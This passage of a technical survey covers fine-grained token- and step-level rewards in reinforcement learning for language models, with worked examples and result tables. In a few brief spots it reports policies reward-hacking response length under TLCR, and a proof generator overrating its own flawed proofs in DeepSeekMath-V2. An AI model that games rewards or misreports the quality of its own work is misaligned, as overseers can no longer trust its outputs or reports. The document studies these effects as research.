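Splitting the scores among tokens therefore accounts for 3.2 of the 5.8 points. The choice of PRM mattered about as much, since P2T with a different PRM reached only 50.0%, less than the better PRM reached with plain step scores. In the comparison with PRIME, P2T averaged 40.7% over the six maths and programming sets, while PRIME averaged 36.0%. SPRO reached 38.4% without a reward model, using log-ratios between the policy and a reference model instead.

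### Confidence in the known answer

When the right answer is on file, the policy's own probabilities can show how close the reasoning has come to it. In GRPO-VPS, Wang and colleagues cut a response into segments at tokens where the policy was uncertain, much as SPO does. At the end of each segment they append the correct answer $y^*$ and read off its probability:

$$C_k = \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x, z_{\le k}), \qquad \hat A_k = r - \bar r + \alpha\,(C_k - C_{k-1})$$

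Here $x$ is the prompt, $z_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ segments, $r$ is the outcome reward, $\bar r$ is its average over the group, and $\alpha = 1.2$. This requires no continuations and no second model.

Suppose the policy gives "62" a probability of 0.2 after the prompt alone and 0.3, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.01 after the four steps of the failed response. If half of the group is right, the outcome part is −0.5 throughout:

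| Step | Change in confidence | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 tickets | +0.10 | −0.38 |
| 2. 6 × 12 = 72 | +0.30 | −0.14 |
| 3. 72 + 10 = 82 | −0.55 | −1.16 |
| 4. The answer is 82 | −0.04 | −0.55 |

The error now gets by far the largest penalty. Unlike PRIME, the method doesn't add up the later changes, so it preserves the differences between steps.

$C_k$ is the chance that the policy would be right if it had to answer immediately. In the terms of Setlur and colleagues, GRPO-VPS measures progress under a prover that stops reasoning and answers. Changes in this prover's chance of success can distinguish good steps from bad ones on easy problems, but on hard problems that chance may stay near zero until the last lines, so a good plan early in the response would get no extra reward. The extra reward also favours stating the answer sooner, which shortens responses but could discourage checking.

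The gains over GRPO were modest, with the average score on four maths sets rising from 41.0% to 43.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 51.2% to 52.3% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's gain came mostly from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems, while its AIME score fell from 18.3% to 15.0%. The larger model improved by only 0.2 and 0.4 points on the two largest sets, and its average was only 0.3 points above the 52.0% reached by GRPO with scores from an existing PRM.

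Responses were 11 to 14% shorter than with GRPO, and this reduction was more consistent than the gain in accuracy. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give a limit of 3,072 tokens for test responses but list average lengths above it.

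## Scoring tokens with a model that corrects the answer

A language model can correct a policy's wrong responses. If it changes as little as possible, the tokens it would replace are probably the ones that caused the failure. For example, if a response contains "72 + 10 = 82" where it should have subtracted, the model would change the plus to a minus and the 82 to 62. This is more informative than marking the whole line wrong, because it shows which symbols were wrong and what should replace them.

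*Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2024) introduced RLMEC, an early method that turns this idea into a token-level reward. RLMEC trains a generative reward model to write corrected solutions, then bases rewards on that model's token probabilities.

### From corrections to token rewards

Building the reward model takes four steps:

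1. The policy answers the training questions, and the researchers keep the wrong responses.
2. A teacher model, Claude 2, receives the question, a correct solution and the wrong response, and names the first wrong step.
3. The teacher rewrites the response from that step onwards with as few changes as possible. Its prompt contains hand-written examples in which only a few tokens differ.
4. A much smaller model, which starts as a copy of the policy, trains on both tasks. On question answering, its corrections were about as accurate as the teacher's.

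Scoring a response does not require a new correction. The reward model receives the question, the correct solution and the response, and then processes the response a second time as if it were the corrected version. One pass gives the probability of every token. Since the model has learned to copy what is right and replace what is wrong, a low probability suggests an error. The reward for token $t$ is

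$$R_t = \mathrm{clip}\bigl(P_{\text{RM}}(t) - 0.5,\ \alpha,\ \beta\bigr)$$

where the limits $[\alpha, \beta]$ are $[-0.1, 0]$ in a wrong response and $[0, 0.5]$ in a right one. With plausible probabilities for the wrong line of the ticket problem:

| Token | Probability | Probability minus 0.5 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.95 | +0.45 | 0 |
| + | 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | +0.40 | 0 |
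| = | 0.97 | +0.47 | 0 |
| 82 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.1 |

Only "+" and "82" get a penalty, of 0.1 each. In a correct response, an approved token with probability 0.97 would get +0.47, which is almost five times the size of the penalty for an error here.

The penalty on 82 is questionable. After "72 + 10 =", 82 is the correct sum. The plus sign has already made success unlikely, so writing 82 hardly lowers the chance further, and its advantage is close to zero. The reward model penalises it because the corrected line ends in 62, and the update makes the policy slightly less likely to add 72 and 10 correctly.

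RLMEC uses the reward in place of the advantage in PPO's clipped objective. It has no value network and, unlike PRIME, does not add up later rewards, so each penalty applies only to the token that received it. The responses all come from the policy as it was before this stage, so the reward model never scores mistakes that the policy only begins to make during training.

Lowering the probability of the plus sign does not tell the policy to write a minus sign. RLMEC adds an imitation loss for this, which trains the policy to write the corrected solution $\tilde y$ when it sees only the question $x$:

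$$L = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x, \tilde y_{<t})$$

The weights $w_t$ come from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Turning "72 + 10 = 82" into "72 − 10 = 62" takes two substitutions, so "−" and "62" get the full weight $\gamma$. Unchanged tokens get $\phi\gamma$, where the factor $\phi$ reduces their influence.

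### What produced RLMEC's gains

Chen and colleagues tested RLMEC on Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters already fine-tuned for the tasks. The scores are average accuracies over four question-answering sets and four mathematics sets. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model only on its own responses that reach the right answer.

| Method | Questions, 7B | Maths, 7B | Questions, 13B | Maths, 13B |
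|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.9% | 37.0% | 64.7% | 41.0% |
| PPO, one reward per response | 55.7% | 35.8% | 64.6% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 60.4% | 24.5% | 66.4% | 30.1% |
| Rejection sampling | 60.8% | 36.9% | 65.3% | 41.3% |
| Rejection sampling plus corrected solutions | 60.9% | 38.1% | 66.3% | 43.0% |
| RLMEC | 62.1% | 38.2% | 68.6% | 44.3% |

RLMEC has the best average in every column, but the PPO and DPO baselines are weak. PPO never improved on the starting model, and DPO was far worse than that model at mathematics, which Chen and colleagues blame on poor preference pairs. A better comparison is rejection sampling with the reward model's corrected solutions added to the training data, which uses the same corrections without token rewards. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it comes within 0.1 points of RLMEC on mathematics. The gap is wider for the larger model, at 1.4 points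 on mathematics and 2.3 on question answering.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method from the 13-billion-parameter version. ECQA and ARC are question-answering sets, and the last column covers the mathematics questions of the general knowledge test MMLU:

| Training | ECQA | ARC | GSM8K | MMLU maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.12% | 62.46% | 56.63% | 41.27% |
| Full RLMEC | 79.49% | 65.19% | 58.15% | 45.07% |
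| Without token-level supervision | 78.81% | 64.52% | 58.38% | 44.45% |
| Imitation loss only | 77.85% | 64.18% | 58.56% | 43.84% |
| Without the imitation loss | 74.34% | 61.32% | 7.35% | 20.12% |

Without the imitation loss, GSM8K accuracy falls from 58.15% to 7.35%, and all four scores are lower than the starting model's. Chen and colleagues explain that the space of possible solutions is too large for a policy to find the right behaviour from token rewards alone.

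GSM8K accuracy is 58.38% without token-level supervision, slightly lower with it, and highest with imitation alone. These three results differ by at most five or six of the 1,319 test problems, so they are effectively equal. The gain on GSM8K therefore seems to come from the corrected solutions, with no sign that finer credit contributed. On MMLU mathematics, imitation alone provides 2.6 of the 3.8 points gained, and token-level supervision adds 0.6, or six questions.

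The evidence for token rewards is somewhat stronger on question answering. Imitation alone provides about half of the gain on ECQA and just under two thirds on ARC. Token-level supervision adds 0.7 points on each set, or about 15 questions. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

They interpret the pattern on mathematics as overfitting. The training data includes GSM8K problems but not MMLU problems, so imitation alone would help on GSM8K and generalise less well to MMLU. This is plausible, but the differences are too small to test it.

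A larger reward model did not help either. When the 7-billion-parameter policy used the 13-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's average score fell by 0.8 points on both kinds of task. Chen and colleagues suggest that a reward model derived from the same base model as the policy gives probabilities better suited to the policy's outputs.

### Learning from edited preference data

RLMEC needs a correct solution for every response it scores. General dialogue usually has no correct solution, but developers have many preference pairs. Two papers from 2024 used edits to turn these pairs into token rewards.

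Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, asked Claude 2 to improve the less preferred response of each pair with minimal edits. Their reward model gives each token a reward $r_t$ and learns that the edited response, of length $T'$, should have a higher average than the original, of length $T$:

$$P(\text{edited} \succ \text{original}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'} r'_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right)$$

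If the original and corrected responses have the same length and each unchanged token gets the same reward in both, the unchanged tokens cancel and only the edited ones affect the loss. The loss doesn't guarantee that these rewards match, because the reward model scores each token based on the preceding text. It can score "The answer is" differently after 62 than after 82.

*TLCR* (2024) labels tokens directly. GPT-4 sees both responses of a pair and revises the rejected one as little as possible. The Levenshtein distance then identifies the changes. Tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced get the label 0, tokens that it put in get the label 1, and the rest get 0.5. A 7-billion-parameter discriminator learns to predict these labels from the text so far, and if $D_t$ is its prediction for token $t$, the reward is

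$$r_t = 2D_t - 1$$

A prediction of 0.1 for the plus sign in "72 + 10" would give a reward of −0.8, and a prediction of 0.5 for "72" would give 0. Once trained, the discriminator needs neither GPT-4 nor a reference answer.

As a control, both papers train an ordinary reward model, which gives one reward per response, on the edited pairs. Xu and colleagues measured how often Claude preferred the policy's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. *TLCR* used MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 80 two-part questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

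| Reward model | Xu and colleagues' win rate | TLCR's MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, one reward per response | 46.5% | 4.68 |
| Edited pairs, one reward per response | 51.2% | 4.21 |
| Edited pairs, token rewards | 51.6% | 5.04 |

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the edited data accounts for 4.7 of the 5.1 points gained. Token rewards add the other 0.4, well within the margin of error of 1.8. The 46.5% figure comes from an earlier publication, so differences in implementation may explain part of the 4.7 points. With token rewards, PPO reached its best result in two hours, compared with four for ordinary PPO.

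In the other experiment, the edited pairs made an ordinary reward model worse, and token rewards more than made up for the loss. This experiment is the stronger evidence that token-level credit helps, because the scores are averages over three runs and the control uses the same edited data. GPT-4 made the edits and judged the results, which could favour the method. But five human annotators who compared four systems on 100 prompts also chose the TLCR policy most often, with 45% of the votes.

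How the rewards are scaled also matters. A policy trained with fixed rewards of −1, 0 and +1 scored only 4.89 on MT-Bench. Removing either all the negative rewards or all the positive ones led to reward hacking. Without negative rewards, the policy wrote longer responses to collect more positive tokens, and without positive rewards, it wrote shorter responses to avoid penalties.

*TLCR* also argues that RLMEC's reward model is so inadequate that training depends heavily on regularisation. The ablation of RLMEC without its imitation loss supports this criticism.

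### Correcting one step and continuing from there

If imitating corrections is what helps most, one could drop the token rewards and use the corrections only as training examples. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, do this with single steps, which they call interventions. The policy corrects itself, so the method needs no stronger teacher:

1. The policy writes a response that turns out to be wrong.
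2. The same model compares the response with a reference solution, finds the first error and writes one replacement step. Yang and colleagues discard replacements that give away the final answer.
3. The policy continues from the good prefix and the new step. The intervention stays in the training data only if at least one of 32 continuations succeeds.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the policy to write the good prefix followed by the new step.
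5. Ordinary GRPO training with outcome rewards follows.

Yang and colleagues first checked whether the interventions help. They took 334 olympiad-level problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts, and sampled continuations from different points:

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 40 | 0.10% |
| Good prefix | 31 | 0.07% |
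| Good prefix and the original wrong step | 29 | 0.07% |
| Good prefix and the replacement step | 80 | 1.56% |

The policy was going to fail anyway, so its success rate is practically the same with and without the wrong step. Methods that measure advantages by resampling, such as VinePPO and SPO, would therefore give this step almost no penalty. The correction supplies a step that the policy would rarely have found by sampling and that has a clearly positive advantage.

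The choice of text to imitate made a large difference. In a separate test on 235 problems, the fine-tuned policy solved 202 at least once. It solved only 162 when fine-tuning left out the good prefix, probably because the policy then reached other intermediate results where the new step didn't help. Adding the successful continuation to the training text cut the number to 111. Yang and colleagues think that copying complete solutions makes the policy explore less during the later reinforcement learning.

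After 400 steps of GRPO, the policy trained with interventions did better than one trained with GRPO alone:

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT Nov. 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 41.6% | 26.2% | 20.8% |
| GRPO | 23.5% | 46.5% | 35.2% | 22.7% |
| Reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% |
| Complete rewrites, then GRPO | 15.5% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 23.9% |
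| Interventions, then GRPO | 25.6% | 49.8% | 36.2% | 28.2% |

The last two columns count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. The paper's headline gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench is over the untrained model. The gain over GRPO is 2.2 points, on 40 hand-picked problems. The method's overall average in the paper is 5.5 points higher than GRPO's, but that average includes the reward on the training problems. On the four tests alone, the lead is 3.0 points.

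Small corrections clearly worked better than large ones in these experiments. When the model rewrote its entire solution using the reference solution, or imitated the reference directly, the final policy was worse on average than with GRPO alone. Interventions are usually under 200 tokens, while a full response averages nearly 7,000, so the policy itself wrote almost all of the training text. Training on text to which the policy assigns low probability made its later output more random, which hinders reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with a process reward model.

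*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) applies the same idea to spans that average less than two tokens. If the instruction is to reason in Chinese and the policy starts in English, an editor replaces the first English words and the policy continues from there. Only the replacements contribute to the edit loss. Leaving out the prefix presumably does less harm than in mathematics, because the correct language does not depend on the preceding argument.

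### A prompted editor in place of a trained one

The closest recent relative of RLMEC's reward comes from Ye, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Edit, Don't Imitate*, who train models to solve geometry problems from diagrams. Their teacher sees a text description of the diagram, a reference solution and the policy's wrong response, together with an instruction to correct all errors with the smallest possible edits. As in RLMEC, it never writes the correction and only gives probabilities for the existing tokens. But it needs no special training, and its probabilities are compared with the policy's own instead of with 0.5:

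$$k_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x_{\text{edit}},\, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the problem as given to the policy, and $x_{\text{edit}}$ is the full input to the teacher $\pi_T$. For wrong responses, the update lowers the probability of tokens with $k_t > 0$ and ignores the rest. For correct responses, training uses GRPO.

Suppose a correct word has several good synonyms, so the teacher gives it a probability of only 0.3. RLMEC's rule would penalise this word in a wrong response. The newer rule would penalise it only if the policy had given it a probability above 0.3.

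About 2% of the tokens in wrong responses meet the condition. In one 515-token response, the policy mistook the hypotenuse of a triangle for another side. A teacher without the editing instruction flagged 224 tokens, many of them in correct passages. The editing teacher flagged a position in the mistaken phrase but missed some later repetitions of the mistake.

Training collapsed when Ye and colleagues included the other 98% of tokens. The teacher is given the response and mostly copies it, so it assigns nearly every token a high probability. This copying dominated the loss, and the policy's output became increasingly random. Training on a random 2% of tokens led to the same collapse. RLMEC also removes the reward for copied tokens in wrong responses, by capping token rewards there at 0.

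With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a 2-billion-parameter policy answered 55.4% of Geometry3K test questions correctly, compared with 44.7% after plain GRPO and 48.7% when the teacher had the description but no editing instruction. An 8-billion-parameter policy did not benefit from the editing instruction, scoring 69.9% with it and 70.8% without it. Ye and colleagues tried five weights for the correction term in the loss, and the smaller policy beat GRPO at only one of them, scoring between 36.6% and 44.2% at the other four. Its gain needs to be confirmed with repeated runs before anyone can rely on it.

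### Where small corrections fail

Most of these methods need a reference solution during training. Without one, the interventions in *InT* solved 47 of the 334 hard problems instead of 80, and their success rate fell from 1.56% to 0.17%. The geometry policy's accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.1%.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) avoids reference solutions by telling the model only whether its response was right. It first fine-tunes the model on about 6,000 of the model's own successful revisions. This reviser then scores the policy's responses token by token, and the policy learns to match the reviser's probabilities. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight mathematics and programming tests rose from 49.8% to 60.3%, compared with 53.1% for a variant of GRPO. Fine-tuning alone reached 57.6%, so once again most of the gain came from imitating corrections.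 The token-level phase added 2.7 points and roughly halved the length of the responses.

This approach still depends on the model sometimes correcting itself successfully. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) builds corrections by contrasting the responses within a GRPO group, which presumably requires at least one correct response, and on the hardest problems there may be none. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, more than 80% of groups contained no correct response at the start of training.

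A wrong response can also have several valid corrections, and the smallest one may be the least useful. Changing only the 82 in the last line of the failed ticket response to 62 would make the final answer right but leave the faulty addition in step 3. The instruction to correct all mistakes rules this out, but such a correction would still pass a check of the final answer.

The reference solution may also use a different method from the response. If the reference first calculates that each friend owes 24, a careless corrector could replace the correct line "3 × 2 = 6" and so penalise it. RLMEC's prompt for finding the first error warns the teacher that another method can be equally correct. Two papers from October 2026 address the same mismatch. *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) makes local repairs to the policy's own reasoning and bases the token-level training on them. *Learning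 from Evolving Errors* (2026) quotes the first flawed step and writes guidance for repairing it, so the teacher does not have to work out how a complete reference solution relates to the response. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also quotes the first wrong sentence, and excludes everything before it from the loss.

Errors of strategy are even harder to score. Suppose a policy attempts a proof by induction where only a counting argument works. Each line may be correct, so there may be no wrong token to find. If the corrector switches to the counting argument anyway, it replaces nearly every token, and the token rewards become an almost uniform penalty on the whole response.

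A single new step can redirect an attempt, but it usually did not in *InT*, where interventions led to at least one correct continuation for 1,076 of 4,048 hard problems (27%). For the other 73%, the model may have written a poor correction or failed to use a good one, so not all of these failures are errors of strategy. Some reflect the ability of the corrector, since interventions written by a 30-billion-parameter model raised the number of problems solved in the earlier test from 80 to 101 of 334.

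## Scoring steps with a judge model that gives reasons

A model that can correct a wrong step can also explain the error and leave the rewriting to the policy. A generative PRM writes its assessment of a step before giving a verdict. For step 3 of the failed ticket response, it might write that a coupon reduces the price, so the 10 dollars should be subtracted from the 72, and conclude that the step is incorrect. Writing the assessment first lets the model redo the calculation before it judges the step, and people can read why a step scored badly.

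### How a written verdict becomes a number

The simplest method is to read the verdict as a label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Another uses the model's probabilities for the words "yes" and "no" after the assessment. *Generative Verifiers* (2024), an early work on judges that reason in writing, samples $K$ assessments $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and averages the resulting scores. With the probabilities rescaled to sum to one, the score for a problem $x$ and solution $y$ is

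$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid x,y,z_k)}{P(\text{yes}\mid x,y,z_k)+P(\text{no}\mid x,y,z_k)}$$

Suppose a judge assesses step 3 three times and once mistakes the coupon for an extra charge:

| Assessment of "72 + 10 = 82" | Probability of "yes" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The coupon should be subtracted | 0.02 | 0 |
| The total should fall, not rise | 0.05 | 0 |
| The 10 dollars are an extra charge | 0.95 | 1 |
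| Combined | 0.34 (average) | 0 (majority) |

The average keeps some of the judge's uncertainty, which the majority vote discards. But when the probabilities are this extreme, the average nearly equals the share of "yes" votes.

### Training on filtered assessments

*Generative Verifiers* trains its judge on assessments written by a language model that could see a reference solution. The judge trains without the reference because it won't have one when it scores new solutions. Only assessments with the right verdict on the whole solution are kept, but their reasons can still be wrong. An assessment that wrongly blames step 1 for the failed ticket response would pass this filter, because the response is wrong.

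Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, used a stricter filter to train their judge, ThinkPRM. They had the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview assess solutions from PRM800K step by step. They kept an assessment only if its verdict on every step matched the human label and it was at most 4,096 tokens long. Supervised fine-tuning needed 1,000 assessments, covering about 8,000 step labels, and took 1.5 hours on one GPU for a 14-billion-parameter model. In a separate test, training on 65,000 assessments filtered by step labels produced a clearly better judge than training on 128,000 filtered by outcome.

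Khalifa and colleagues tested several models as judges before and after this training. The scores are for the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench. An output counts as unusable if, for example, the model repeats itself endlessly or never reaches a verdict.

| Judge | F1 before | F1 after | Unusable before | Unusable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4% | 1.4% |
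| 7 billion | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| 14 billion | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9% | 15.1% |

Some of the improvement, especially for the smallest model, comes from learning to finish with a readable verdict. But ThinkPRM also scored up to 8 F1 points higher than a discriminative PRM with the same base model, even though that PRM was trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K.

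These F1 scores are computed from one yes-or-no verdict per solution. They measure whether the judge detects that a solution is wrong, which is easier than finding the first error, so they are not comparable with the ProcessBench scores of other PRMs.

ThinkPRM also did better than the discriminative PRM outside mathematics when selecting among sampled answers. It led by 8% on 86 physics questions and by 4.5% on 200 programming problems, which is a difference of only about seven questions and nine problems.

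GenPRM, another 2025 judge model, also learned from filtered assessments. According to Zheng and colleagues, it uses extra computation at test time to make its scores more stable.

### Training the judge by reinforcement learning

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, argue that learning from a fixed set of assessments soon stops helping, and train their judge by reinforcement learning instead:

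1. The policy learns to mark its own step boundaries, so that each step serves one purpose. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, this cuts the average number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8 without changing its accuracy.
2. The policy writes 16 continuations from the end of each step. One of the labelling rules calls a step good if the success rate after it is more than 0.7 times the rate before it.
3. The judge reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, and writes four assessments that each end in a verdict.
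4. A verdict earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates the judge.

With this threshold of 0.7, "72 + 10 = 82" counts as bad, whereas it would count as good under the hard labels of *Math-Shepherd*. But the judge is prompted to look for explicit errors, while the label measures a change in the policy's chance of success. A correct step that lowers this chance enough to be labeled bad therefore trains the judge to report an error that isn't there.

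To separate the effect of writing reasons from that of reinforcement learning, Xiong and colleagues compared average F1 for finding the first error on ProcessBench:

| Judge | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, supervised | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| With reasons, supervised | 23.1 | – |
| With reasons, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

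Reinforcement learning adds 10 to 12 points even without reasons. Writing reasons adds another 12.6 points for the larger model but only 1.9 for the smaller one, which presumably reasons too poorly to benefit much. The weak result for supervised training with reasons doesn't necessarily contradict ThinkPRM, which started from models already trained to reason at length and learned from a much larger model's assessments.

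The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9 when trained on labels based on the effective reward of Setlur and colleagues, while a supervised discriminative judge trained on the same labels scored 39.7. A discriminative PRM of the same size trained on human labels scored 56.5, though it has a different base model from the 7-billion-parameter judge. The judge took a lot of compute to produce, with 14 days on eight GPUs to label the steps and another five to train it.

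Outcome labels would avoid most of that cost. The judge in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) labels every step and then the final answer, but is rewarded only for its verdict on the answer. The hope is that predicting the outcome will require the judge to track whether each step is valid. On an easy problem it may not, because a judge could solve the ticket problem itself, see that 82 differs from 62, and earn the full reward whichever step it blamed. Xiong and colleagues compared their judge with RL-TANGO, an earlier judge trained only on outcomes, and RL-TANGO scored 43.9.

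### Using a judge's verdicts to train the policy

Xiong and colleagues used StepWiser to choose among several correct responses to the same problem, then fine-tuned the policy on the ones with the highest average step score. They did not use it as a reward in the policy's reinforcement learning. Accuracy on two mathematics sets averaged 63.0%, compared with 61.9% when a discriminative judge chose the responses and 60.9% when only the final answer counted. The lead over the discriminative judge is small, but StepWiser led with all three labelling rules.

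Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, put the judge inside the training loop. Their judge is an ordinary language model of 70 or 72 billion parameters with no special training:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to a problem.
2. The judge reads each response with its steps numbered, along with the reference answer, and lists the wrong steps. It does this four times.
3. A vote decides which steps count as wrong. A majority vote needs at least half of the four lists to include a step, and an intersection vote needs all of them.
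4. Each token gets the reward below, and training standardises these rewards over all tokens in the group.

$$R_t = 2r - w_t$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $w_t$ is 1 if token $t$ belongs to a wrong step and 0 otherwise. For four ticket responses, two right and two with the same error in step 3, and with steps of equal length, the advantages are:

| Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
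|---|---|---|
| Right responses | 2 | +0.96 |
| Correct steps in wrong responses | 0 | −0.75 |
| Step 3 in wrong responses | −1 | −1.61 |

The correct steps still get a penalty, about half as large as the error's. The judge is prompted not to mark a step wrong only because it builds on an earlier mistake, so "The answer is 82" also gets −0.75.

With a majority vote, CAPO raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four mathematics sets to 34.8%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. When a judge graded only the whole response, the score was 31.1%, which suggests that the gain came from the step information. However, GRPO did no better than the supervised fine-tuning that preceded it (31.3%). The learning rate was fifty times lower than the one Xiong and colleagues used for their judge, so a better-tuned GRPO might narrow the gap.

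For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average rose from 21.6% to 23.7%, but all of this gain came from the 40 problems of AMC 2023. On the other three sets, CAPO averaged 22.7% and GRPO 23.2%.

In a separate comparison, withholding the reference answer from the judge lowered the Qwen model's average only slightly, from 33.1% to 32.4%. A judge about ten times larger than the policy can apparently find many of the policy's errors without it.

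### A verifier for proofs and a second verifier to check it

A mathematical proof often has no final answer for a program to compare, so a judge may be the only available source of reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained such a judge, which they call a verifier, together with a model that writes proofs:

1. Mathematicians score a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).
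2. The verifier learns by reinforcement learning to list a proof's problems and give it a score $s'$. If the expert score is $s$, the reward is $1-|s'-s|$.
3. Mathematicians score the verifier's written analyses, and a second verifier learns to predict these scores.
4. The first verifier trains further, with its reward multiplied by the second verifier's score for its analysis.
5. The proof-writing model, or generator, trains with the first verifier's score as its reward.

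The second verifier is necessary because the reward in step 2 does not depend on the verifier's reasons. A verifier that correctly scores a flawed proof as 0 earns the full reward even if the flaw it describes does not exist. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise supervises both the evaluation process and the verdict, for judges that compare two complete responses.

With the second verifier's feedback, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the second verifier also measured this quality, so the first verifier may partly have learned to produce analyses that the second one rates highly.

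The generator must also assess its own proof. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the score the generator gives itself, and $m$ the quality of its self-analysis. If $m = 1$, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
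| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal error therefore pays more than denying it, and repairing the error pays most of all.

This reward is for the whole proof, and GRPO applies it equally to every token, so no step gets its own advantage even if the verifier's text identifies the faulty line. Locating the error still helps, because the generator can repair the line before it submits the proof.

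As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training data. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the second verifier votes on whether each reported problem is real. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score are confirmed, that score becomes the label. A proof is labelled 1 only if no analysis finds a real problem. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped. This procedure replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training.

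Human experts judged that the final model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. It used a lot of computation at test time, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. The results show that a judge's score can train a strong proof writer, but how much the second verifier contributed is unclear without a comparison run.

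### What judging costs

To estimate how much text a judge adds for each training response, we start with the 7-billion-parameter policy in *StepWiser*, which writes an average of 768 tokens in 6.8 steps. ThinkPRM's training assessments average 1,037 tokens for a whole solution, which is a reasonable guess for one critique. For a judge that assesses each step separately, we assume 500 tokens per step, well below StepWiser's limit of 3,096. The computation per generated token is roughly proportional to model size, so we count a token from a 72-billion-parameter judge as about ten policy tokens in the table.

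| Source of step scores | Tokens written per response | Computation relative to the response |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative PRM, 7 billion parameters | 0 | one reading |
| One critique, 7-billion-parameter judge | 1,037 | 1.4 times |
| One assessment per step, 7-billion-parameter judge | 3,400 | 4.4 times |
| Nine continuations per step, as in VinePPO | 23,500 | 31 times |
| Four critiques, 72-billion-parameter judge, as in CAPO | 4,148 | 56 times |

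The estimate for continuations assumes each is half as long as a full response. By these estimates, a judge the same size as the policy uses much less compute than resampling, but four critiques from a much larger judge use more. For a group of 16 responses, CAPO's judge would generate about 66,000 tokens. The estimates leave out reading the prompt, which takes less compute per token than generating text but is repeated with every call.

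Judging each step separately is impractical for long reasoning. Xiong and colleagues found that reasoning models often write more than 150 blocks separated by blank lines, with about 30 tokens in each. At 500 tokens per assessment, the judge would write 75,000 tokens to assess a 4,500-token response. They did not test reasoning models, citing limited resources, but they expect that merging the blocks into larger steps would help.

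### Self-preference, inconsistency and persuasive errors

A judge may be too lenient with text from its own model or model family. When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They addressed this with the reward for honest self-assessment. Afterwards, on 31 shortlisted olympiad problems, the proofs that the generator rated highest scored well above its average proof. However, those scores came from the same verifier used to train the generator, as did the grades in an in-house comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

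*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that such a test is circular and recommends evaluating with an unrelated judge, human judgements or an automatic check. The expert grading of the competition proofs meets this standard, and so do CAPO's tests, which compare final answers. But CAPO always paired a policy with a judge from the same model family, so its experiments cannot show whether the judge overlooked mistakes common to that family.

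Verdicts also change with the wording of the prompt. Khalifa and colleagues found that on OlympiadBench problems, the untrained QwQ model had an F1 of 50.6 when asked for one overall verdict, 65.4 when asked for the first wrong step, and 40.1 when asked for a verdict on each step.

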